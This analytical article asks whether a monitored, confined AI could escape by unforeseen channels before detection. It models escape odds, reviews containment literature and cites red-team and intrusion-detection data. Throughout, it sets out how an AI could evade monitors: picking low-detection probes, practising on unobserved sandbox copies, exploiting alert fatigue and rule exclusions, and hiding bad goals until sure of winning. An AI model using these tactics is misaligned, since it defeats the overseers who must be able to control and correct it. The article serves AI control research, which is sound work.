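# Can a monitored AI find an unforeseen way out without being noticed? Experiments, detection and reasoning

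## The argument from unforeseen channels and the reply from experiment

AI confinement, also called boxing or containment, means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through routes its operators have approved. A confined system might run on a computer with no network connection, or inside a software sandbox that blocks all but a short list of operations, and give its answers to a person through a text window. Systems are confined because people don't yet know what they can do or what goals they have. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, wanted a place where researchers could test an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the range of human abilities) before anyone knew these things about it.

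The standard objection is that a capable enough system will escape by a route its overseers did not foresee. One reply is that evolution and human attackers found such routes only through long trial and error, and that a monitored system could not do the same without being noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave both sides a real case to argue over.

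### A contractor and a bank account

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives an everyday example of confinement. An employer hires a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. This need not be a problem, because the employer pays him for his work, keeps him away from the company bank account, and counts on social and legal pressure to make stealing not worth the risk.

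Extending Carlsmith's example slightly gives us two terms needed to discuss the dispute. An escape channel is any way Bob could get at the money without approval. The employer knows about some of these channels, such as the banking password, and guards them. But suppose an old laptop in the stationery cupboard still logs in to the bank automatically, and nobody guards it because the employer has forgotten it. The laptop is an unforeseen channel, which is an escape channel that the people guarding the system haven't accounted for.

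Bob does not know about the laptop either. To find it, he has to open cupboards and switch things on. Each of these acts is a probe, meaning an action taken at least partly to learn whether a channel exists or works. What he learns from a probe is feedback. Feedback can be pass or fail, as with a password box, or it can show how close he is, as with a worn combination lock that gives slightly whenever one digit is right. A four-digit code takes up to 10,000 tries with the first kind of feedback and up to 40 with the second.

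Most probes also leave a trace, which is any record or effect that a keeper could in principle observe, such as a line in the bank's log or a cupboard door ajar. Detection requires somebody to notice the line in the log, understand that Bob caused it and not the bookkeeper mistyping, and do something about it. Bob's experimentation budget is the number of probes he can expect to make before detection stops him. He may be able to avoid using up this budget by running an unobserved trial, such as buying the same lock and practising on it in his garage, where his employer cannot see him.

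### Why keepers would miss a channel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the general idea behind the objection in entries for Arbital, an online reference site. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. A top chess program is uncontainable for a novice at the board, but the novice can easily contain it in the wider world, knowing that it will not reach out and upset the board. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a stronger condition, in which people do not know all the rules of the domain and might fail to recognise a winning strategy even if told about it beforehand, like an 11th-century reader given the blueprint of a modern air conditioner.

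Every computer, including one used to confine an AI, sits in the wider world. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a chess match that no chess manual contains, among them drugging the opponent, switching pieces while he looks away, and forcing badly designed circuits to act as a radio that reaches a nearby wireless network. *Rich domain* takes the radio example from an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, used transistors to form one. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* raises the same worry. As the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* puts it, a boxed AI has to interact with the world to be of any use, and small interactions are hard to eliminate. Engineers can wrap a computer in metal mesh to stop radio signals once somebody has thought of them, but the objection is about channels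 that nobody has thought of yet.

Why expect a stronger searcher to find one of them? *Strong uncontainability* offers two kinds of evidence. Some domains are rich and partly unknown; human psychology is one, and the exploits people have found in it so far often came as a surprise. There is also the record of past mismatches. The 10th century could not have contained the 20th, although both consisted of the same species. That comparison is weaker than it looks. If the brains were the same, the 20th century owed its advantage to a thousand years of accumulated experiment, done in the open and with plenty of feedback, and a confined system would have to get such knowledge from somewhere. (It might get a good deal of it from its training data.)

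Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. This does not settle whether such a system can escape either, because an unpredictable system may still have no way out. For example, a novice cannot predict where a grandmaster will move a bishop, but can be certain that it will stay on squares of the same colour.

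For actual computers, the better evidence comes from attackers. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, searched a public database of security flaws for the common sandboxes and virtual machines (programs that run one computer inside another). Every major product they looked at had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years, and the rate of new discoveries suggested that many more remained. They saw no reason to think that any of these products could withstand an intelligence above the human level. The database shows that many unforeseen channels exist, but it doesn't record how many failed attempts came before each entry, and people who hunt for flaws can normally do so on their own machines, at their leisure.

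The people containing an AI also don't have to foresee a particular flaw to limit its effects. According to MIRI's slides *The AGI Containment Problem*, "Vulns aren't magic", and engineers can identify types of vulnerability and their consequences in advance. A barrier against a whole class of flaws also stops flaws in that class that nobody has discovered yet.

The 2016 paper by Babcock and colleagues has the fullest picture of how an escape might go. They imagine an AGI whose only objective is a high score at Super Mario Brothers. It starts by running and jumping, then explores everything else the game allows, including what a programmer would call bugs, which to the AGI are as much a part of the world as electricity is to us. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code inside the game, which makes it possible to score 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in the score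 field. But the software around the game may copy the score into a wider field, and then a player could score even higher by breaking out of the game and running code on the server. Babcock and colleagues mean this as a warning. However, their imagined system gets out by playing, trying odd things and reading the score, so its escape depends on a great many probes with graded feedback.

### Four premises

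The reply starts from that dependence on probes. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Past discoveries of unforeseen channels needed many trials with real feedback.
2. A confined system would need such trials too.
3. Its trials would leave traces.
4. Its keepers would notice the traces and act on them in time.

The conclusion that the keepers will stop the system before it finds a way out follows only if premises 2, 3 and 4 all hold. If premise 2 is false, a system can work out a channel from what it already knows and use it correctly the first time, so an alarm has nothing to react to until the system is outside. Premise 3 is false if the system needs a thousand trials but can run them undetected, either on a copy of the sandbox or somewhere no instrument covers. Premise 4 can fail because nobody reads the log, because an engineer reads it and sees an ordinary fault, or because the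 right person understands it an hour too late.

The human who talks to the system is a channel that everybody foresees, and it illustrates the problem with premise 4. Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes a game in which one person plays a boxed AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to let it out. Yudkowsky played five times as the AI and Justin Corwin 26 times, and both won often, though not always. Each message from the AI player is a probe, and each answer shows how close it came to working. The gatekeeper has the complete record of these probes but sees it as a conversation.

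Premise 1 is a claim about history, so it tells us about a present system only by supporting premise 2. Premise 2 could be false even if premise 1 is true. Evolution has no model of the things it alters and human attackers have limited patience, so a better reasoner might need far fewer trials than either. A counterexample to premise 1 also wouldn't show that premise 2 is false of a particular system. An attacker may once have guessed a hidden flaw at the first attempt, but with much more knowledge of the target than this system has of its surroundings. Even so, one well-documented first-time guess would weaken the case for premise 2 more than another hundred laborious searches would strengthen it.

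The wording also leaves quantities unstated, because "many" trials has to mean more than the experimentation budget. If a system needs fifty probes to find a way out, an alarm that reliably goes off by the tenth will contain it, but an alarm that goes off around the two-hundredth will be too late.

### Where the parts come from

The reply in this form is an assembly, and different authors supply different pieces of it. Several of them do not believe the conclusion.

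The containment papers treat premises 3 and 4 as something to build. Babcock and colleagues proposed layers of defence in which an attacker reaches an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones. Intrusion detection would let developers notice any attempt and shut the system down before it could build on its progress. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues added that such alarms penalise failed attempts and keep a system from accumulating progress over time. They advised hiding the details of the alarms from an AGI, since it might try to bypass them, and warned that developers might ignore or disable alarms that look like false positives, "to disastrous effect".

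Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, comes closest to the whole reply, although he writes about self-improvement rather than escape. He argues that a boxed AI trying to improve itself in secret can use only methods that it can invent before it is superintelligent and that an outside observer cannot see. He calls these two requirements "rather contradictory". For instance, building a model of itself would more than double the computing power it uses, and somebody could read that off a meter. Applied to the search for a way out, this argument is close to premises 2 and 3. Turchin nevertheless expects confinement to fail eventually, so he recommends running the full system only a limited number of times. He collects more than fifty measures that together might well hold a human-level system, but he doubts that they would hold a superintelligent one.

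Carlsmith gives a version of premise 4 based on deterrence, in which a system may not try to get out if it expects bad consequences for getting caught. But he notes that if Bob were better at hacking, he might get into the account without his employer ever knowing, and that if he were better at avoiding detection, he would have less reason to behave. Security and monitoring therefore have to improve as the system becomes more capable.

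Even Yudkowsky relies on failures being noticed, though in another setting. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect catastrophe, considers people who use an AGI for some drastic act such as burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He remarks that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at that, because other people will notice. He does not say the same of an AI trying to get out. He also claims that minds much smarter than ours could learn from less evidence than we need, which counts against premise 2. Alongside this claim he cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself. AlphaZero does show that a machine need not learn from people. But it learned by trial and error on an enormous scale, which was possible because it had the exact rules of Go to practise on, so it is better evidence for the power of unobserved trials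 than for learning from little evidence.

Babcock and colleagues found the field divided on how much evidence a strong reasoner needs. They contrasted Yudkowsky's view with that of Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, who held that knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation, and they judged the existing theory insufficient to answer practical questions. A post called *Side-channels* suggests depriving the system of feedback. Its author accepts that computations tend to leak information outward but argues that keepers can prevent information from leaking in. Keepers would give the system error-correcting memory but no clock, network functions or randomness, and would train it only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics. The program could then send out radio signals but never learn whether anyone received them. The author concedes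 that neither the sandboxing nor the choice of inputs happens by default, and developers who train a model on internet text have already given up the restriction on inputs.

### Infeasible, or only noisy

The reply has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that escape through an unforeseen channel is infeasible because the budget always runs out before the AI succeeds. The weak version is only that an attempt would give warning, because some probe would fail and the people monitoring the AI would notice that it was looking for a way out. A single unnoticed escape would refute the strong version, but the weak version can survive an escape if a failed probe was noticed early enough beforehand to be useful.

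In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano (2022) holds something like the weak version about AI development generally, but does not discuss confinement. He agrees that people must get alignment (making an AI pursue what its makers intend) right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something from earlier tries. Training rewards systems for doing impressive things, so he expects that before any system can do something decisive, earlier ones will have done something slightly less impressive where people could see it. A commenter on the post applies this idea to deceit, suggesting that AI systems may begin to deceive people before they are good at it, which would leave some chances to correct course.

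Christiano's views do not support the strong version. He sees "very little chance" that humanity would keep meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere. One of the hard problems he lists is an AI that tampers with sensors by means so unfamiliar that people could not recognise the tampering even after studying it for a very long time. Premise 4 would then fail even if every trace were recorded.

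Yudkowsky's list also contains the case against the weak version. He argues that an AI with bad goals would want to give no sign of them until it was nearly certain of winning once it acted openly. Such a system would rarely or never test its containment, so even careful overseers would get no warning. Christiano's point about training only partly answers this, since a system can show its abilities in its daily work without trying to escape. Christiano also grants that there may be no "fire alarm" that produces agreement about the danger, and that the world might respond unproductively even if everyone did agree. A warning that led to no useful response would leave premise 4 unmet, because detection includes acting on what one has seen.

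## The odds of success before detection

Whether a confined system escapes before its operators stop it depends largely on two probabilities: s, the chance that any one probe opens a way out, and d, the chance that a failed probe leads to detection, which stops the system. Suppose for now that both stay the same from probe to probe, and that the system keeps trying until it escapes or is caught.

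### A model with two numbers

Each probe can end in three ways. It succeeds with probability s. It fails and brings detection with probability (1 − s)d. Otherwise it fails and nothing happens, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − d), and the system tries again. To succeed on its third probe, for example, the system must first get through two uneventful failures. Adding up the chances of success on the first probe, the second, the third and so on gives

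s + s(1 − s)(1 − d) + s(1 − s)²(1 − d)² + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 − s)(1 − d), so the sum is s divided by 1 − (1 − s)(1 − d). Multiplying out the denominator gives the chance of success before detection:

s / (s + (1 − s)d)

Failures that nobody notices do not appear in the result because they lengthen the search without changing whether success or detection is likely to come first. The odds therefore depend on how s compares with d. When s and d are small and equal, the system gets out about half the time.

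If no probe ever succeeds, the system makes 1/d probes on average before detection stops it, and this average is its experimentation budget. When d is 1%, the budget is 100 probes, but the actual number varies a good deal. Half of all such systems would be caught by the 69th probe, and about 13% would still be going after 200.

| Chance that a probe succeeds (s) | Chance of getting out if d is 1 in 100 | Chance of getting out if d is 1 in 10,000 |
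|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |

With the same monitor, the system in the top row escapes 1 time in 100 and the system in the bottom row escapes 92 times in 100. A system that reasons well enough to try the most likely routes first could therefore escape even if the monitor works exactly as designed.

The system could also improve its odds by choosing probes that are unlikely to be noticed, even if they rarely work. Repeating a probe that works once in 1,000 tries and gives the system away once in 100,000 leads to escape about 99% of the time, though it may take a thousand tries or more. The figure is only 53% for a probe that has a one-in-ten chance of working and the same chance of giving the system away. So if keepers measure d on typical probes, they will overestimate it for a system that picks its probes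 carefully.

The formula assumes that every probe has the same independent chance of success, which isn't true of many searches. In some, each step builds on the last and nothing works until the end. If a search needs N failed probes before it can succeed, the chance of completing them undetected is (1 − d)^N, or approximately e^(−Nd). If d is 1 in 10,000, a search that needs 200,000 failed probes exceeds the budget by a factor of 20, and the system has about a 2 in a billion chance of completing them undetected. If d is 1 in a million, the same search uses a fifth of the budget, and the chance is about 82%.

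A system that needs 200,000 tries on average, but could succeed on any one of them, has a much better chance against the stricter of these monitors, at nearly 5%. The strong version of the reply, that escape is infeasible, is therefore far better supported for slow cumulative searches than for lucky guesses.

Feedback matters for the same reason. Suppose each wrong try at the four-digit code has a 1% chance of getting Bob the contractor caught. If he learns only whether the whole code is right, he gets in about 1% of the time. With the worn lock, he gets in at least 68% of the time, because he learns more from a wrong guess, even though his first guess is no more likely to be right.

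### Three factors of detection

The number d is the product of three probabilities: that the probe leaves a trace, that a keeper notices the trace and understands it, and that the keeper then acts in time. Premise 3 of the reply is about the trace, and premise 4 is about noticing and acting.

Because the factors multiply, d can never be larger than the smallest of them. If each is 90%, d is 73% and the system will rarely get a third probe. If the keepers record 99% of probes, notice only 1% of those they record, and act on 99% of those they notice, d is just under 1% and the budget is about 100 probes. Perfect recording would leave the budget at about 100, while hiring enough people to notice half of the recorded probes would cut it to about two.

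A weak factor does damage unnoticed because the other two can look excellent in an audit. An engineer who checks the logs will find nearly every probe in them, and a manager who checks past incidents will find that staff dealt promptly with everything they reported, but neither will see that some logged probes were never read.

If the system runs its trials on an unobserved copy of the sandbox, the people monitoring the real one see none of them, so the first factor and d are both zero. The formula then gives a probability of 1 for any s above zero, which means the system only has to keep trying. It still has to use its discovery on the real target afterwards. That step may fail if the copy differs from the original, but it might be the only one that leaves a trace where anyone is looking.

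### A thousand false alarms

Even an accurate monitor can leave probes hard to notice, because innocent actions far outnumber them. Suppose a monitor checks a million innocent actions and ten probes in a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent actions and has a 90% chance of flagging each probe, the keepers receive about 1,000 false alerts and 9 real ones, so under 1% of the alerts are real.

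Statisticians call the mistake of overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the idea to a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, assuming two intrusions a day that each affect ten records. Even a detector that caught all twenty records would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of the records instead, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%. The share depends mainly on the false alarm rate, and catching more intrusions raises it very little. In the example with ten probes, catching all ten raises the share of real alerts from 0.89% to 0.99%.

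Axelsson expected people to stop trusting an alarm well before false alarms became that common. Nobody had yet run the experiments for computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device when half of its alarms are false. He also repeated old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

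Real alert streams are at least as lopsided as Axelsson's example. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts reaching one security operations centre, the office where an organisation's analysts watch its network. Between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day, and 0.01% of them were true attacks, or roughly two to thirteen a day. Another 49% correctly flagged activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* still lists Axelsson's constraint as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

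Suppose the keepers have time to investigate 50 of the day's 1,009 alerts and choose them at random. A probe still has a 90% chance of setting off an alert, but there is only about a 5% chance that anyone investigates it. So d is at most 4.5%, and the budget rises from about one probe to about 22, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Over the whole day, the keepers have a 37% chance of investigating at least one of the nine real alerts.

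A second automatic screen would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. With the same error rates, both screens would flag about eight of the ten probes and only one innocent action, so nearly nine in ten alerts would be real. But when one program flags an innocent action, another usually flags it too, for the same reason.

### What happens on ordinary networks

No public dataset gives d for a confined AI, but there is a good deal of evidence on how well organisations notice human intruders. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, covers the attacks its consultants investigated in 2025. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days the year before. For espionage groups, and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers, the median was 122 days. The victims' own staff were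 the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, and in the remaining 14% the attackers announced themselves, usually to ask for money.

If the chance of discovery were the same every day, a median of 14 days would mean a chance of about 5% a day, and a median of 122 days about 0.6%. To convert these into a value of d, we would need to know how many risky actions an intruder takes in a day, which Mandiant does not report. The figures also leave out intruders nobody found and those who gave up before getting in.

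Exercises come closer to measuring d, because the attackers know what they did. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, sends its own teams to attack organisations that have agreed to it. In 2022 one team spent three months on a large infrastructure operator whose security programme the agency considered mature. The team first tried to stay hidden, and nobody detected it. It then carried out 13 actions meant to provoke a response, including scanning the network from inside, sending out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data and creating a new account with full administrative powers.

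Ten of the 13 actions drew no reaction. In the other three cases, staff isolated one machine, antivirus software deleted one malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. Counting all three responses gives a d of about 23% for these deliberately loud probes. Counting only the isolation of the machine, the one response that clearly hindered the intruder, gives about 8%. Thirteen actions at one organisation are too few to tell these values apart, but even the higher one leaves a budget of four loud probes. For the quiet probes of the first phase, d was too small to measure.

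Each of the three factors failed somewhere in these exercises. Traces were missing or useless in CISA's 2023 attack on a federal agency, which went undetected for about five months until the team told the agency about it. Some of the agency's servers logged only the name of each program that ran, not its location, so a malicious copy in a different folder looked identical to the original. The staff did not watch one common type of outgoing traffic because they believed their parent organisation was watching it.

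The team left other traces. The agency's security software had caught and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first, which arrived by email, but reviewing those alerts was not always part of the analysts' daily routine. One afternoon, a bug in the team's software sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic across the network, and the agency's tools did not classify it as unusual.

Action failed in a different case. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in 2024, describes an infrastructure organisation whose own security staff had found and reported the flaw that later let the attackers in. Its leaders gave the repair a low priority. (People also disregarded warnings in the 2026 OpenAI incident.)

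### Two organisations, one attack

The most useful exercise for our purposes is one CISA published in August 2026, because it used nearly the same methods on two organisations at once. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes how thousands of false alerts overwhelmed analysts at the first, a government services body. Many of these were marked as more serious than the real alerts. When staff eventually looked at a real alert, they could not work out who owned the system or what it did, and they recorded a false positive. The attackers read the analysts' email to find out whether anyone suspected them, and nobody did.

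At the second organisation, a water utility, three employees clicked on malicious links. Each click produced an alert of only medium severity, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The utility's analysts cut off all three computers within 20 minutes, one of them within two minutes. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the quick response to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting analysts act without asking permission, not to a bigger budget.

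In both places the attackers left traces and the software raised alerts. The difference was whether anyone noticed and acted, which was enough to move d from nearly zero to nearly one for this kind of attack. To continue the exercise, the utility's staff ran the attackers' program on an internal machine, and from there the attackers took full control of the network. The network was very weakly secured on the inside and had depended on the high d at the entrance.

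### A watched AI is a different kind of suspect

These organisations had to pick out an unknown intruder from hundreds or thousands of legitimate users, whereas the keepers of a confined AI know which system to watch. They can record every command it issues and every word it writes, and they can give it so few legitimate tasks that any attempt to open a network connection is suspicious. Few innocent actions then resemble probes, so false alarms are rare and the base-rate problem mostly goes away. The keepers can also pause the system without interrupting an essential service such as a water supply. All this could make d much higher than on an office network.

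The people monitoring an AI lose much of their advantage when it does useful work. A system that writes and tests software will try commands that fail, install unfamiliar packages and search directories, and one used to find security flaws will probe constantly. Those monitoring it then face an alert stream like the one Yang and colleagues found, in which about half the alerts correctly report harmless activity.

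An AI's speed also puts the people monitoring it at a disadvantage. Twenty minutes was a very good response time against a human attacker, but a program that makes one attempt a second can make 1,200 more in that time. Human criminals already exploit such delays. Mandiant found that the median time between one group breaking in and handing access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. For an AI, an alarm that automatically pauses the system is far more useful than one that emails an engineer, but every false alarm then interrupts the work, and the people monitoring the AI will be tempted to turn the alarm off.

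The published exercises are also not a fair sample, because organisations request or agree to them and CISA writes up the ones that others can learn from. They are good evidence that a probe can be recorded without anyone noticing it, and that two sets of keepers with similar alerts can have very different results. But they don't give the value of d for a laboratory that has built its monitoring around a single known system.

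### Blind spots and repeated guesses

A single gap in a monitor may hide every probe of a certain kind, whereas the simple model assumes that each failed probe gives the keepers a new and independent chance of detection. When analysts at the federal agency identified one of the CISA team's malicious programs, they wrote new rules to find others like it. The rules uncovered several similar programs but none that used the team's other six systems for controlling infected machines. Many more probes through any of those six might also have gone unnoticed.

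This makes very small probabilities untrustworthy. The 2-in-a-billion figure for a search of 200,000 probes holds only if the monitor has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of catching each one. If there is a 1% chance that the monitor can't detect any probes of that kind, the chance of an undetected search is at least 1%, however long the search goes on. Nobody could know a monitor well enough to put the chance of such a flaw as low as one in a billion. This is a greater concern for unforeseen channels, because people may not have thought to watch a channel they haven't imagined.

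They may still catch the probes if they look for unusual behaviour in general. Axelsson distinguishes detectors that look for known signs of attack from those that flag whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. The second kind can catch a method that nobody has seen before, but it raises more false alarms on harmless new behaviour, and a patient attacker can train it to accept his activities as normal by introducing them gradually.

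Dependence between probes can also help the keepers. In the table above, a success rate of 1 in 10 led to a 92% chance of escape because the system could keep trying, and each try had an independent chance of success. But a system might be 10% confident in a single theory about its sandbox, and if the theory is wrong, every probe based on it will fail. Its chance of escape therefore stays at 10% however often it tries, and repeating the attempt only uses up its budget. The sandbox may also have no way out within the system's reach, in which case s is zero for every probe. The effect of repeated tries depends on whether s stands for luck that varies from one try to the next or for uncertainty about a fact that stays the same.

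### Suspicion that adds up

So far we have assumed that each probe is judged separately, and many real monitors do work this way. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied a large public collection of detection rules written in the Sigma format. The rules they analysed check each log record without reference to earlier ones. If one user takes ten slightly odd actions, an analyst may therefore consider each one separately and dismiss it for a good reason.

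Keeping count changes the odds dramatically. Go back to the thousand false alerts and nine real ones, and suppose that the million innocent actions come from 1,000 accounts with 1,000 actions each. An innocent account will set off one false alert a day on average. The account making the ten probes will set off about ten. If the keepers ignore single alerts and respond only when one account reaches seven in a day, they will catch the prober about 99% of the time, and an innocent account will trouble them roughly once in twelve days. They are using the same monitor with the same error rates. (Real false alarms tend to cluster around a few noisy programs, so the actual gain would be smaller.)

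Mandiant similarly advises analysts to connect related events instead of reviewing alerts one at a time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all. Waiting lets the prober make its first few attempts without triggering a response. If the threshold is seven alerts a day, a system that needs only five probes has about an 18% chance of triggering a response, and only because false alerts may raise the count to seven. Counting alerts therefore works well against long searches but badly against a system that needs very few tries.

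An intruder can also spread out its probes so that no count gets high enough to raise an alarm. CISA's teams did this by switching between many stolen accounts. An intruder can also spread its probes over time, because old records get deleted. Mandiant reports that intrusions using one hidden program lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. A confined AI has one account unless somebody gives it more, and its keepers could store its entire history. They are therefore much better placed than a company to notice spread-out probes, provided that they examine the history as a whole.

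### Many copies, one monitor

Developers often run many copies of the same AI. Whether this raises the odds that one gets out depends on whether the keepers stop every copy when they detect one. Suppose 100 copies each have a 1% chance of getting out before detection. If the keepers stop only the copy they detect, the chance that at least one gets out is about 63%. If they stop all of them, the copies together get only the 1/d probes that a single copy would get alone, so the group's chance is still 1%.

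Under the second arrangement, one false alarm halts a hundred pieces of work. A slow response also makes the arrangement less effective, because a hundred copies each making one attempt a second will make 120,000 attempts in twenty minutes. Copies that can exchange messages also share what they learn, so the others can avoid repeating one copy's failure. A hundred copies also produce a hundred times as many innocent actions as one copy for the keepers to sort through.

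Intruders on ordinary networks plan for defenders removing their points of access one at a time. In the exercise that CISA published in 2024, the team used a different method to keep its access to each of four servers, so that finding one would not reveal the other three.

### After an alarm

The last assumption, that d stays the same, often fails because d falls after the keepers respond to an alarm. When a detection rule raises too many false alarms, the usual remedy is an exclusion, a line that makes the rule ignore a certain program or user. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to the Sigma collection of detection rules, in which maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. They estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only defence against a particular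 technique.

Each exclusion may be sensible when somebody writes it. In one of the study's examples, a rule detects programs that read the part of Windows memory where passwords are kept. In 2021 a maintainer added a line to make the rule ignore a routine Windows program that kept setting it off. That program is in a protected folder, which an attacker would need special privileges to write to. But a program with no privileges could meet 64.1% of the exclusions that refer to a file's name or location just by having the right filename. The study covers a shared collection of rules, and individual organisations may tidy up their own versions more often.

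A confined system can gain more from having one kind of action excluded from monitoring than from many undetected probes. Suppose that at the first alarm, the keepers are equally likely to stop the system or to decide that the alarm was false and exclude that kind of action from then on. The system then has an even chance of being able to make unlimited probes of that kind undetected, whatever the value of d. This can happen without any planning by the system. If it sets off alarms through harmless clumsiness in its first month, the keepers may no longer be watching for the same actions in its second.

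An alarm can also make keepers more watchful, and the weak version of the reply, that an attempt at least gives warning, depends on this. In the 2024 case, CISA officially notified the organisation of the flaw its team had used to get in. The defenders began to search, declared an incident a week later, and over several weeks cut the team back to four machines. They made one of their discoveries by noticing that somebody was using an administrator's key at unusual hours and for unusually long sessions. The team had to spend time rebuilding its position, but it still reached some of the sensitive systems it was after.

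## How far reasoning can reduce the number of experiments

Whether 100 probes are enough depends on how much each one rules out. If each probe rules out half of the remaining possibilities, 20 probes can identify the right one among a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If each probe rules out only one possibility, as with guessing a password, the search takes about 500,000 probes on average, however clever the guesser is. Suppose a monitor catches one failed probe in 100. A system would then finish the first kind of search undetected about 82% of the time, and the second kind about 0.01% of the time.

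Premise 2 of the reply is that a confined system would need many trials. Whether this is true therefore depends on which of these searches an escape resembles and on how many possibilities the system can rule out by reasoning before it tests anything.

### Halving and guessing

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analyzes both cases for a learner that questions a teacher. In the halving case, the learner keeps a list of every theory that fits the answers so far. It then proposes a rule that classifies each possible example the way most of those theories do. The teacher either accepts the rule or gives an example that it gets wrong. At least half of the listed theories got that example wrong too, so each correction eliminates at least half of them, and finding the right theory among a million takes about 20 proposals.

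For the password case, Angluin imagined a teacher who has not yet chosen the password. The teacher says no to every guess while any untried string remains, so each guess rules out only one string. If the password has n binary digits, every strategy needs 2ⁿ − 1 guesses against this teacher. If the learner can instead ask whether a list contains the password, and the teacher must name the password when the list omits it, one question is enough. Software does much the same when an error message prints the value the program expected.

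The figure of 500,000 also assumes that all the passwords are equally likely. Bob the contractor would need about 5,000 tries on average to find a four-digit code among the 10,000 possible ones. If he knows that his employer uses a birthday, only 366 codes are left and the average falls to about 180. If each test halved the possibilities, the same knowledge would only reduce the number of tests from 14 to nine. Prior knowledge saves the most tests when each test rules out the fewest possibilities. It doesn't help when a machine has picked the code at random.

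### Which channels resemble which search

Machine learning researchers study this contrast as active learning, in which a program chooses its examples instead of receiving them at random. The standard example is finding a threshold. If a filter blocks every message above a certain size, the system can send a message of middling size, see whether it gets through, and then test the middle of the half that must contain the limit. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that cutting the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples but only log(1/ε) chosen ones. It also cautions that such exponential savings typically require a fairly simple set of theories and favourable noise.

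If the filter lets through only the sizes inside one narrow window, most tests fall outside it, and a failure at one size reveals almost nothing about the others. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) measures this difficulty with the star number, which is defined by comparing a baseline theory, such as "the filter blocks everything", with rival theories on a set of test points. The star number is the size of the largest set in which every point has a rival theory that disagrees with the baseline at that point and at no other point in the set. It is 2 for thresholds, about 2,000 for windows that cover at least a thousandth of the range, and infinite for windows of any width.

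When tests are free of noise and the learner wants high accuracy, the number of tests needed in the worst case is at least roughly proportional to the star number. Hanneke and Yang remark that most of the sets of theories that interest learning theorists seem to need so many tests that choosing them is essentially no better in the worst case than taking them at random. The same is true of Bob's search through the cupboards, because he learns nothing about the next cupboard when he finds one empty.

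| What the system is looking for, among a million possibilities | What one failed test rules out | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| The largest message that a filter lets through | Half of the remaining sizes | 20 |
| A window of 1,000 message sizes that a filter lets through | About 1,000 sizes | 500 on average |
| One randomly chosen key | One key | 500,000 on average |

Many real channels combine halving and guessing. Working out which software runs the sandbox is close to halving, because each observable detail, such as the wording of an error message, rules out some versions. Finding the one way out of a large network is closer to guessing. A system might identify the software version in a dozen tests, and what it knows about that version might then leave it very little to guess.

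An example of success can also turn the second kind of search into the first. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) considers a learner that can ask for a counterexample to a whole set of theories, and shows that for windows this can be exponentially more powerful than testing one point at a time. A message that got through gives the learner a point inside the window, and about 20 further tests locate each edge. If a confined system can read a log of messages that other programs sent successfully, it can copy one of them and get its example without sending anything.

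### Two conditions for the saving

Halving works only if the true answer is among the theories the learner is considering and informative tests are available. If the true answer is missing, testing either eliminates every theory or leaves a wrong one. The survey *Active Learning* (2020) reports Kääriäinen's result that choosing one's tests typically brings no exponential improvement in this situation.

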